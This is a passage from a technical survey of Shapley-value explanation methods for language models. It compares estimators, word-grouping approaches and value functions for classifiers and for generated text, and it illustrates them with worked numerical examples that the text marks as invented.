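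Some of the placements are odd too. BShap is listed as a different kind of explanation, even though it gives each feature one ordinary Shapley value computed with a fixed baseline. The Shapley Taylor index and Integrated Hessians are not listed that way, although both score interactions between features, which ordinary SHAP scores don't show.

### Four tiers of applicability to text

Mosca and colleagues also rate how easily each method can explain a neural language model, considering whether its code is available, whether it suits text and how complicated it is.

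| Tier | Meaning | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready off-the-shelf | The code works as it is | 6 | SHAP, HEDGE, ConceptSHAP |
| Adaptable | The code needs simple changes, or there are clear instructions for writing it | 6 | Neuron Shapley, GrammarSHAP |
| Potentially applicable | The method needs strong assumptions and a lot of programming | 16 | SAGE, asymmetric Shapley values |
| Not relevant | The method is only useful in other domains | 4 | SubgraphX, for graphs |

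"Ready" here means ready to run. None of the criteria concerns faithfulness, so a method can reach the top tier without evidence that its scores describe the model. The single row for SHAP also includes LinearSHAP, which works only on linear models and so can't explain a neural network.

The recommendations don't follow the tiers closely. For ordinary word scores, Mosca and colleagues call HEDGE "arguably the most suitable choice", or L-Shapley, C-Shapley and PartitionSHAP where speed matters more, and all four are in the top tier. But for an overall picture of a model they recommend SAGE, which is in the third tier, as are all three methods they suggest for texts with a known causal structure. For models that take a graph such as a social network alongside the text, they recommend SubgraphX, which is in the bottom tier.

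They ran no experiment to compare the methods, so this advice rests on their judgement. They argue for HEDGE because a hierarchy of phrases can contain more information than a list of word scores, but the extra information could be wrong. They devote a short section to criticisms, including those of Kumar and colleagues and of Merrick and Taly, but these don't affect the ratings.

### Neuron Shapley

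Three of the recommended methods score something other than the words of a single text. For debugging, Mosca and colleagues suggest Neuron Shapley, whose players are parts of the network. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, define v(S) as the network's performance, such as its accuracy, when only the neurons in S are working. They disable a neuron by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, because setting it to zero would also change the average signal that reaches later layers. They do not retrain the network for each coalition, because that would take far too long.

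Their program estimates the scores by disabling the neurons one at a time in random order and recording how much each step lowers performance. Two shortcuts make this practical. Once performance falls below a set threshold, the program counts the contributions of the neurons remaining in that order as zero. It also keeps a confidence interval for each neuron's score and stops sampling a neuron once it is clear from the interval whether that neuron belongs in the top 100. On a network with 2,976 filters (units that each detect one pattern across an image), most scores needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000.

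Ghorbani and Zou tested the scores on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Disabling the ten filters with the highest scores cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 cut it to 8%. Disabling 20 random filters made no difference. In a face-analysis network that was biased against Black women, disabling a few filters reduced the disparity without much loss of overall accuracy.

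These results are useful for repairing a network, but both networks process images. Mosca and colleagues illustrate the method with a sketch of scores for 768 neurons in BERT, a widely used language model, but they did not calculate any actual scores. A high score also doesn't show what a neuron does, so an engineer would still have to find that out by other means.

### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, developed SAGE to measure how much each feature helps a model across a whole dataset. Their value function uses the loss, a number that measures how far predictions are from the true answers:

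v(S) = average loss with no features known − average loss with the features in S known

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review classifier has an average loss of 0.70 when it receives none of the words. The loss falls to 0.50 with only the words of praise, 0.60 with only the negations, and 0.30 with both. Praise reduces the loss by 0.20 if added first and 0.30 if added second, so its SAGE value is the average, 0.25. Negations reduce it by 0.10 if added first and 0.20 if added second, so their value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the total reduction.

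Some older measures of feature importance remove one feature from the complete set, which makes two perfectly correlated features both look useless. Others test each feature alone, which underestimates features that work best together. Covert and colleagues avoid both errors by averaging each feature's contribution over all coalitions of features.

A SAGE value is the average of the SHAP values that explain the loss instead of the output, but calculating it that way is slow. Covert and colleagues instead sample random orders of the features across the dataset and stop when the estimates are precise enough. They define absent features by conditional removal, but their algorithm uses interventional removal.

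SAGE and SHAP values for a word can differ because SAGE measures whether using the word improves the predictions. The header word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier would probably have a positive SAGE value on messages from the same collection, where it helps. On messages from elsewhere, its value could be negative even if the classifier relied on it just as heavily.

For text, the number of features is the size of the vocabulary, so Mosca and colleagues suggest grouping similar words, for example "terrible" with "disaster". Somebody has to choose the groups, and grouping can hide cases where the model treats words in the same group in opposite ways.

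### ConceptSHAP

A concept is something more general than a word, such as the quality of the acting in a film. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) look for concepts automatically and represent each as a vector. They call a set of concepts complete if an input's scores on those concepts are enough to recover the model's prediction. Their method searches for a set that is as complete as possible and easy to interpret.

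ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the credit for completeness among the concepts. Suppose completeness runs from 0 to 1, and "acting" alone reaches 0.50, "plot" alone 0.40 and the two together 0.80. Each concept's score is the average of what it reaches alone and what it adds to the other. "Acting" gets 0.45, the average of 0.50 and 0.40, and "plot" gets 0.35, the average of 0.40 and 0.30. The scores add up to 0.80, and the missing 0.20 shows that the two concepts leave part of the model's behaviour unexplained. SHAP's word scores don't show such a gap, because they always add up to the full change in output.

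Completeness has the same weakness as fidelity, because concepts that are enough to reproduce a prediction may not be the ones the model used. Yeh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known concepts and on real images and text. They also ran user studies. Of the three methods, this one has the most direct evidence for use on language.

### Tasks that produce text

Mosca and colleagues warned that SHAP-based methods offered little support for tasks such as machine translation and question answering. The available methods seemed to be built only for classification, apart from a few examples in the SHAP library's documentation. They called this "a strong limitation" and encouraged readers to look for alternatives.

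Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that a method that scores input words can explain only one number at a time. A sentiment classifier has one probability to explain, but a translation of 30 tokens has at least 30, one for each token. Researchers can explain each token separately, but this may not capture how the token choices combine. Several groups have since worked on Shapley values for language models that generate text, including Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) in *llmSHAP*.

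### Where the wider reviews put SHAP

SHAP was slow to appear in reviews of language processing. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) does not mention it, although more than 1,500 papers cited Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper that year. Danilevsky and colleagues found 107 papers by searching titles from four major conferences between 2013 and 2019 for terms such as "interpretability", and kept the 50 that explained how a model arrives at its result. Of these, 29 scored the importance of features, often with attention or gradients, and eight used surrogates, for which LIME is the survey's standard example.

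In the same survey, Danilevsky and colleagues found that 32 of the 50 papers had no standard evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of whether some examples matched intuition. Twelve papers compared explanations with a known answer, and nine had people judge them, with between one and 25 judges. *Position* (2026) still argues that explainability research must put foundations ahead of ad-hoc methods.

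Danilevsky and colleagues also ask how much of the path from input to output an explanation covers. One system for maths word problems shows the operations that lead to its answer but not how it derived them from the text, while another adds a written account of the steps. SHAP covers very little of this path, because it connects the words to the output without describing anything in between.

Madsen and colleagues include SHAP in their survey. They arrange methods by how abstract the explanation is and how much information the method needs. KernelSHAP ranks lowest on both scales because it highlights words and only queries the model. LIME needs slightly more information because it also uses the dataset. But they hesitate to call SHAP fully post-hoc, because it requires that a text with masked words still be a valid input. If training did not prepare the model for masks, the only way to fix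 this afterwards is to change the model.

Lyu and colleagues group explanation methods into five families: comparison with similar examples, analysis of a model's internal structures, backpropagation (including gradients), counterfactual intervention and self-explanatory models. They place SHAP and LIME under counterfactual intervention, as surrogate models that erase parts of the input. Calderon and Reichart also call both methods surrogates but place them under feature attribution, with gradients and attention. Both reviews describe the surrogate as a local approximation of the black box. That description fits LIME better than SHAP, because SHAP's kernel gives high weight to one-word fragments as well as to nearly complete texts.

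The reviews disagree more seriously about how far to trust SHAP's scores. Mosca and colleagues present SHAP's theory as its main strength and note that many consider the method a gold standard. Lyu and colleagues accept that Shapley values are locally faithful in theory, but they found no empirical evidence that SHAP's approximations of them are too. LIME, by contrast, had recovered 90% of the important features in tests on models that people could interpret directly.

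Madsen and colleagues report that there may be no post-hoc method of scoring inputs that is faithful for every model. Lyu and colleagues decline to name a most faithful family of methods because the methods within each family differ too much. They advise choosing a method that was designed for faithfulness and has passed tests of it. SHAP's design fits this advice better than its test results do.

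### Reviews of large language models

Large language models have changed which explanations researchers use. Calderon and Reichart had a language model classify papers by method and calculated these shares for 2023 and 2024:

| Type of explanation | Language processing, no LLM | Language processing, LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
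| Other feature attribution | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| Natural-language explanation | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |

When one of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand, more than 90% of the labels were correct. With that error rate, a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the growth of natural-language explanations is far too large to be explained by labelling errors. Anyone can get such an explanation by asking the model to explain itself. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption concerning because the reliability of these explanations is still debated. They also point out that a score for every token can overwhelm a reader when the text is long.

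Recent reviews treat word scores as a small part of the subject. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the explanation of large language models into attribution to raw features such as words, which includes SHAP; study of the knowledge inside the model; and research on the role of training examples. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2021 extension of SHAP to transformer classifiers. Zhang's *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) organises methods by the model's architecture, because transformers that encode text raise different problems from those that generate it. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, cover models that work in several languages, which they say no earlier review had done comprehensively.

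*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) says that SHAP gave early work on text a more principled way to add up word scores. It then lists newer problems, including outputs that change with the wording of the prompt, reasons the model writes for itself, and answers that draw on retrieved documents.

*From Models to Systems* argues that when a language model works as an agent with tools such as search engines and code interpreters, even a good explanation of the model is not enough. Users also need to know which tools the agent used, how it used them and how the results affected what it did. For example, if an agent gives a wrong answer because its search returned an outdated page, SHAP scores for only the words in the user's question would not reveal the cause, so the page would have to be scored too.

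## Computing Shapley values for text classifiers

Exact Shapley values for a text of n tokens require the classifier's output for all 2ⁿ coalitions of tokens. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) needed 33.4 seconds on a fast graphics processor to run a BERT-based classifier on 2,000 coalitions. At that rate, the 1,048,576 coalitions of a 20-token sentence would take nearly five hours and those of a 30-token sentence more than six months, and many film reviews have several hundred tokens.

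Some methods estimate the Shapley value from a sample of coalitions, and their error shrinks as the sample grows. Others replace the game with one that needs fewer calls to the classifier, so extra computing time does not bring their scores closer to the original game's Shapley values. With either approach, a small error does not show that the Shapley value was the right explanation.

### Permutation sampling

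Permutation sampling resembles Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method but scores all the tokens from the same random order. The program adds the tokens one at a time and runs the classifier after each addition, so one order gives a marginal contribution for every token and takes n + 1 calls. It then averages each token's contributions over m orders.

In "not bad film", the contribution of "not" is either −0.10 or 0.70, depending on the order. Both are 0.40 away from its Shapley value of 0.30, so the standard error after m orders is 0.40/√m, which is 0.08 for 25 orders and 0.02 for 400. The error for "bad" is the same size, so 25 orders could easily give it a value of 0.08 or −0.08 when its true value is zero. The estimates always add up to the correct total, because the changes within each order add up to 0.30.

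Pairing each order with its reverse removes the error completely in this example. If "not" precedes "bad" in one order, it follows "bad" in the reverse, and the two contributions always average 0.30. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* why pairing works so well in general. Every value function is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2, where Sᶜ contains all the tokens not in S. The even part has the same value for S and Sᶜ, so a token's contribution to it in one order cancels its contribution in the reverse order. The even part therefore has no effect on the Shapley values, but it adds noise to estimates from unpaired samples, and pairing removes that noise.

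### Disagreement between runs

Yang and colleagues measured how much the scores depend on the random seed. They explained one BERT classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and a second BERT classifier's predictions for 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each explanation with five seeds and compared the word rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the words identically.

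| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top-5 words shared | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top-5 words shared | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
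| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 200 coalitions, two explanations of the same restaurant review shared on average only one of their top five words. Yang and colleagues report that earlier studies typically used about 25, 200 or 2,000 coalitions, so some published word rankings probably depended more on the random seed than on the classifier. Permutation sampling may use only 25 orders, but each order needs a call to the classifier for every token, and those calls are harder to run in parallel.

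Rankings became less stable as texts grew longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few short phrases often determine the label, and that a small sample of coalitions can miss some of them. Rank correlation may slightly exaggerate the problem in long reviews, where most words have scores near zero and their order hardly matters. The top-five figures do not have this weakness, but they are also poor.

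Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide disagreement between runs. On Yelp, the error between runs of KernelSHAP with 25 coalitions was close to zero, although their word rankings were almost unrelated. This is probably because a regression with far more words than samples gives nearly every word a tiny score, so the scores cannot differ by much.

### More accurate estimators

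KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the sampled outputs, while several newer estimators first fit a more flexible model. RegressionMSR trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the classifier's output from the list of tokens present, then calculates the trees' exact Shapley values. Since the trees only approximate the classifier, it also samples the difference between their outputs, estimates the Shapley values of that difference and adds them to those of the trees. The additivity axiom guarantees that the Shapley values of the trees and of the difference sum to the classifier's own. If the trees fit well, the difference is small and so is the sampling error.

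OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees only to find the most important interactions, then fits a regression with only odd terms. In one of their tests, the estimators explained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on inputs of 14 tokens. Fourteen tokens form only 16,384 coalitions, so exact values are easy to compute for comparison. Each estimator could make 1,440 calls to the model.

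| Estimator | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 |
| Trees alone, without correction | 0.00036 |
| LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP | 0.000077 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 |

Permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of calls, so it would need about 20 times as many calls to match RegressionMSR, more than an exact calculation takes. Over all eight tasks, OddSHAP had the best average rank, at 1.50 against 2.62 for RegressionMSR. RegressionMSR was more accurate than OddSHAP on this text task and one image task, and OddSHAP was more accurate on the other six. Results from one classifier with 14-token inputs are weak evidence about 300-word reviews. The comparison also leaves out rankings of tokens by importance, which matter more to most readers of an explanation than squared error does.

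### Estimators that learn from earlier explanations

A company that explains thousands of predictions a day might prefer to train a second model to produce the scores, since the trained model needs one pass per text and no calls to the classifier. FastSHAP, which Jethani and others published in 2021 for tables and images, trains such a model on the classifier's outputs for random coalitions, without first calculating any Shapley values.

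Yang and colleagues instead calculated reference scores with 25 random orders per text and trained a BERT model to predict them. They call the result an amortized model, because the cost of the reference scores is spread over all later explanations. It took less than 0.05 seconds per text. They then compared each method's rankings with the reference scores:

| Method | MNLI | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
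| FastSHAP, adapted to text | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Amortized model | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Permutation sampling, 2 orders | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The amortized model was about as accurate as sampling two random orders on MNLI and three on Yelp. This accuracy is modest, but the model is hundreds of times faster than sampling even those few orders. The reference values used to measure accuracy are also only estimates, and a new run of 25 orders had a correlation with them of just 0.75 on MNLI and 0.84 on Yelp.

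FastSHAP's result in this comparison is weak evidence against the method. Two language models had to share one processor's memory, which limited training to 32 coalitions per text, and even then training took three days.

The time saved depends on how many texts need explaining. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 reference explanations were enough for good results on Yelp, but at 184 seconds each, these take nearly 11 days to compute on one processor. Each new classifier requires a new set. Once trained, the amortized model always gives the same scores for the same text, but the training itself introduces some randomness. When Yang and colleagues retrained the model on the same data with different seeds, the correlation between versions was only about 0.77.

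The amortized model can also miss a rare word that triggers unusual behaviour, because it learns which words usually matter and doesn't test the classifier on the text at hand. Yang and colleagues suggest refining its scores with a few random orders. With five orders, the correlation on Yelp rose from 0.61 to 0.71, but five orders alone reached 0.69, so the trained model was contributing very little at that point.

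### PartitionSHAP

PartitionSHAP is part of the SHAP library and was recommended there for sentiment analysis in 2022. It reduces the number of coalitions by arranging the tokens in a tree. Neighbouring tokens form small groups, these form larger groups, and the top of the tree is the whole text. It then calculates Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

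Suppose the two halves of a text are A and B. A's share of the total is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to B:

½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(N) − v(B)]

The program then divides A's share between the two halves of A, once with B absent and once with B present, and continues down to single tokens. Each level has twice as many groups as the one above and twice as many contexts to try them in, so the work quadruples. A balanced tree has log₂ n levels, so the total is about n². The SHAP documentation also gives quadratic growth. For 20 tokens, this means roughly 400 calls instead of a million.

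SHAP's partition method needs about 262,000 model calls for 512 tokens, so users normally set a limit. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the program then often assigns credit to a whole group of tokens without dividing it further. This is reasonable for text, where a group is a continuous passage, but the scores of individual words within that passage carry no separate information.

If no interaction involves more than two tokens, Owen values equal Shapley values whatever the tree. "Not bad film" therefore gets the usual 0.30, 0 and 0. Larger interactions make the tree matter. Suppose the phrase "over the top" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.30, but only when all three words are present:

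| Method | over | the | top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Tree that joins "over" and "the" first | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.15 |
| Tree that joins "the" and "top" first | −0.15 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

The scores in all three rows are exact. A user who sees "top" with twice the score of "the" might attribute the difference to the classifier, when it comes from the tree.

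### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) assume that words far apart in a text hardly interact. L-Shapley (L for "local") therefore computes a word's Shapley value using only that word and its k nearest neighbours on each side, with the rest of the text absent. Computing all n scores takes 2²ᵏ × n model calls, which is 80 for a 20-token sentence when k = 1 and 320 when k = 2.

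C-Shapley, where C stands for "connected", goes further and considers only unbroken runs of words. It would try "not" with "bad film" but never with "film" alone. A run of u words that includes the word in question has the weight

2 / [u (u + 1) (u + 2)]

This weight is the probability that, in a random order, the word comes after the rest of the run but before the words on either side of the run. A run at the edge of a text has a neighbour on one side at most, so it needs a larger weight. Without that correction, "not" in "not bad film" would score 0.05 instead of 0.30.

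The assumption can fail for words only two positions apart. Suppose "a" has no effect in "not a bad film" and the other outputs are the same as before. With one neighbour on each side, L-Shapley never puts "not" and "bad" in the same game. "Not" scores −0.10 and "bad" scores −0.40, a total of −0.50, although the full phrase raised the probability by 0.30. Both words therefore appear to count against a label that the classifier chose with a probability of 0.80. Using two neighbours on each side would fix this case.

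Chen and colleagues prove that L-Shapley's expected error is at most 4ε and C-Shapley's at most 6ε, where ε is an upper bound on how strongly a word depends on words outside its neighbourhood once some of the words inside that neighbourhood are known. The proofs apply to conditional removal, but the experiments replaced absent words with padding, so the proofs do not cover the experimental scores.

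In those experiments, every method could call the classifier four times per word, which limited L-Shapley to one neighbour on each side. Chen and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. L-Shapley did best on IMDb film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat KernelSHAP and permutation sampling on news articles. On questions and answers from Yahoo, C-Shapley did best by a wide margin and L-Shapley did poorly, probably because that classifier, a recurrent network, relied on longer phrases. This test does not measure how close the scores are to the exact Shapley values, so a method could do well and still approximate them poorly.

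### Interactions and HEDGE

A way to avoid dividing the effect of "not bad" between two words is to report the interaction itself. The interaction of tokens i and j, when the coalition T is already present, is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Δᵢⱼ(T) measures how far the joint effect of i and j differs from the sum of their separate effects when the words in T are present. For "not" and "bad" with no other word present, it is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.80. It is also 0.80 when "film" is present. The Shapley interaction index averages Δᵢⱼ(T) over all coalitions T without i and j, with weights |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. Both weights are ½ here, so the index is also 0.80. "Film" has zero interaction with either of the other words.

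A text of 300 tokens has 44,850 token pairs, which makes interactions harder to estimate than single-token scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which extends the RegressionMSR approach to pairs and larger groups. ProxySHAP fits decision trees to sampled coalitions and computes the trees' exact interactions in polynomial time. In tests on 54 datasets, including text datasets, it had lower errors than earlier methods with both small and large numbers of model calls.

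Correcting for the gap between the trees and the classifier is less reliable for interactions than for single scores. Thies and colleagues show that, for interactions among up to k tokens, the variance of the correction can grow like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled coalitions. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Users who skip it on longer inputs will get the trees' interactions, which may differ from the classifier's no matter how many coalitions they sample.

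*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) describes HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. In "not bad film", the interaction is 0.80 across a cut after "not" and zero across a cut after "bad", so HEDGE splits off "film" first and keeps "not bad" together until the next step.

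HEDGE then scores each phrase by how strongly the classifier prefers the predicted label given only that phrase. The classifier gives "not bad" alone a probability of 0.80 for "positive" and 0.20 for "negative", so the phrase scores 0.60. "Not" scores −0.20 and "bad" scores −0.80. These scores show that "bad" is negative and that "not" reverses it, which the Shapley values of 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad" do not show. But HEDGE's scores are not Shapley values, and the scores of the parts do not add up to the score of the phrase. They also depend on how the classifier treats fragments, which may be very different from how it treats the same words in a full review.

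### GrammarSHAP

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) takes its phrases from a parser, a program that divides a sentence into grammatical units such as noun phrases, whereas HEDGE finds them by querying the classifier. GrammarSHAP starts with single words and moves up the parse to whole sentences. At each level it runs KernelSHAP with every phrase as one player, so the words in a phrase are always present or absent together.

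They first replaced absent phrases with words from a set of background texts, as KernelSHAP normally does. This was slow, and it gave high scores to the marker that BERT uses to separate sentences. Switching to mask tokens removed that marker from the explanations and made the program 60 times faster. On a laptop, it averaged 183 seconds per text over 20 texts, compared with 2 seconds for PartitionSHAP and 3,554 seconds for a version of KernelSHAP that adds up the word scores within each phrase.

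Those times don't measure accuracy, and the researchers compared the explanations only by eye. They preferred GrammarSHAP because it found both positive and negative passages in mixed reviews, while KernelSHAP found only passages that matched the overall label. Shapley values can be positive or negative, so they can't be the cause of this failure, which was probably due to the background texts or sampling error. A classifier also may not group words as a grammar does. For example, GrammarSHAP would still score noun phrases for a classifier that ignores them and reacts to "bad" wherever it occurs.

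### Choices that change the scores

The approach that needs the least computation leaves the classifier's output out of the value function. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, build games from attention weights and gradients, so they do not have to run the model on each coalition. In one version, v(S) is a sum with one fixed term per token in S. A token's contribution is therefore the same whatever order the tokens are added in, and its Shapley value is its own term. The method also sets negative gradients to zero, so no token can count against the prediction. The scores are exact for this substitute game, but Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe the original model only as well as the game does.

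Users of ordinary SHAP methods also choose a game, often without noticing, through how they replace absent tokens. Yang and colleagues used padding, GrammarSHAP uses mask tokens, and TransSHAP inserts random words. SHAP's text tool lets the user choose the mask token and whether to collapse a row of masks into one, which hides how many words are missing. These choices affect interactions as well as word scores. In the earlier example, masking gave "bad" alone an output of 0.30, which makes the interaction between "not" and "bad" 0.60 instead of 0.80.

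The choice between words and subword tokens also matters. A tokenizer might split "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", and a coalition could then contain the second piece without the first, which reverses the meaning. TransSHAP avoids this for BERT classifiers. In *BERT meets Shapley*, Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021) give KernelSHAP a list of whole words, let it replace some of them, and only then pass the new sentence to BERT's tokenizer, so each word gets one score. Using whole words also reduces the number of possible coalitions, since each extra piece would double it.

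Kokalj and colleagues tested the plots on people but did not report running times or errors. They acknowledge that random replacement words can produce ungrammatical and meaningless sentences, and planned to have a language model suggest better ones. That would bring the method closer to conditional removal, so the new scores would measure something different, even if they were less noisy.

Finally, the user chooses which number to explain. Chen, Song and colleagues explained the logarithm of the probability. Another common choice is the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at a probability of 0.50 and has no upper or lower limit. These are the exact Shapley values for "not bad film" on each scale:

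| Output | not | bad | film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability | 0.93 | −0.46 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Log-odds | 1.59 | −0.20 | 0 | 1.39 |

"Bad" has no net effect on the label's probability but a negative net effect on both other scales. Its two possible contributions, −0.40 and +0.40, cancel as probabilities. In log-odds they are −2.20 and +1.79, because log-odds stretch differences between probabilities near zero and one. By default, SHAP explains whatever number the model function returns, so two people explaining the same classifier can disagree about the sign of a word's contribution if one uses probabilities and the other uses raw scores.

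## Shapley explanations of generated text

A sentiment classifier gives every coalition of words a probability for the same label, but a chatbot writes a reply, and removing one word from the prompt can change the reply's wording, length or meaning. There are too many possible replies to list the probability of each, as a classifier does for its labels. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different replies of ten tokens.

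Chatbots also usually choose each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same shortened prompt can give different values of v(S) on two runs. Prompts can be very long because they often include retrieved documents. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) handled as many as 20,000 input tokens. Evaluating each coalition takes more computation than it does for a classifier, because the model normally needs one pass for every token it generates instead of one pass in total.

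### Turning a reply into a number

Researchers have mostly used three value functions for generated text:

- **Probability of a fixed reply.** The program generates a reply to the full prompt once, then calculates how probable that exact reply is under each shortened prompt. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, do this for question answering.
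- **Next-token probability.** Here v(S) is the probability of one particular token at one position. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, explain the token that comes directly after the prompt.
- **Similarity between replies.** The program generates a new reply for each coalition and measures how closely it resembles the reply to the full prompt. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, compare the words of the two replies. In llmSHAP, Naudot and colleagues compare embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent meaning.

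SyntaxShap, SPEX and ProxySPEX need token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold or report only for a few likely tokens. TokenSHAP and llmSHAP need only the reply text, so they work with any chatbot.

The choice can change which word looks most important. Suppose someone types "Australia capital please" and the model replies "Sure, it is Canberra". The table gives invented replies to shortened versions of the prompt and their similarity to the original reply. Similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two replies' word counts.

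| Words present | Reply | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | How can I help? | 0 |
| Australia | It is a country | 0.50 |
| capital | Of which country? | 0 |
| please | Sure, what is it? | 0.75 |
| Australia, capital | Canberra | 0.50 |
| Australia, please | Sure, it is big | 0.75 |
| capital, please | Sure, which is it? | 0.75 |
| All three | Sure, it is Canberra | 1 |

For the probabilities, suppose the reply begins with "Sure" 80% of the time if "please" is present and 20% of the time otherwise, and that "it is" always follows. The next word is then "Canberra" with a probability of 0.90 if "Australia" and "capital" are both present, 0.30 with only "Australia", 0.10 with only "capital" and 0 with neither. These are the exact Shapley values:

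| Value function | Australia | capital | please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the full reply | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the full reply | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "Sure" as the first token | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "Canberra" after "Sure, it is" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

"Please" has the highest score in two rows, the middle score in one and zero in the other. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "Canberra" should use the last row, but a program can't identify "Canberra" as the important token unless it is told to. The similarity score is especially crude here, because the correct reply "Canberra" scores 0.50 and the non-answer "Sure, what is it?" scores 0.75.

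### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt measure similarity with TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that appear in many texts. That would give "Canberra" more weight in the example. Their program generates a reply with each token removed in turn, then one for each coalition in a random sample of the others. A token's score is the average similarity over the coalitions that contain it minus the average over those that don't. The program then normalises the scores.

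Despite the name, this formula does not give Shapley values. With every coalition included, it gives the Banzhaf value. This measure, also from game theory, weights all coalitions equally and does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. In the example, the scores before normalisation would be 0.31, 0.06 and 0.56, which total 0.94 instead of 1. With no random coalitions, the ranking is the one obtained by deleting each word once. The printed algorithm would never draw a random coalition, because it takes the smaller of two numbers where it presumably should take the larger.

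To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words got lower scores than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so 0.017 suggests a lot of noise, and TokenSHAP's result is only about twice as large. The test also assumes that a random word has little effect on the reply. If an inserted word did change the reply, a faithful explanation would give it a high score.

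### SyntaxShap

Amara and colleagues reduce the number of coalitions by using grammar. A parser arranges the words of the prompt in a dependency tree, with the main word at the top and each other word below the word it modifies. A coalition may contain any of the words at one level of the tree, but it must also contain all the words at the levels above. A word's score is its average contribution to the allowed coalitions at its own level and higher ones.

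This leaves 25 coalitions to test for a word on the bottom level of a ten-word prompt whose four levels hold one, three, four and two words. An ordinary Shapley value would require 512. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the scores no longer satisfy the efficiency axiom. Symmetry holds only between words on the same level.

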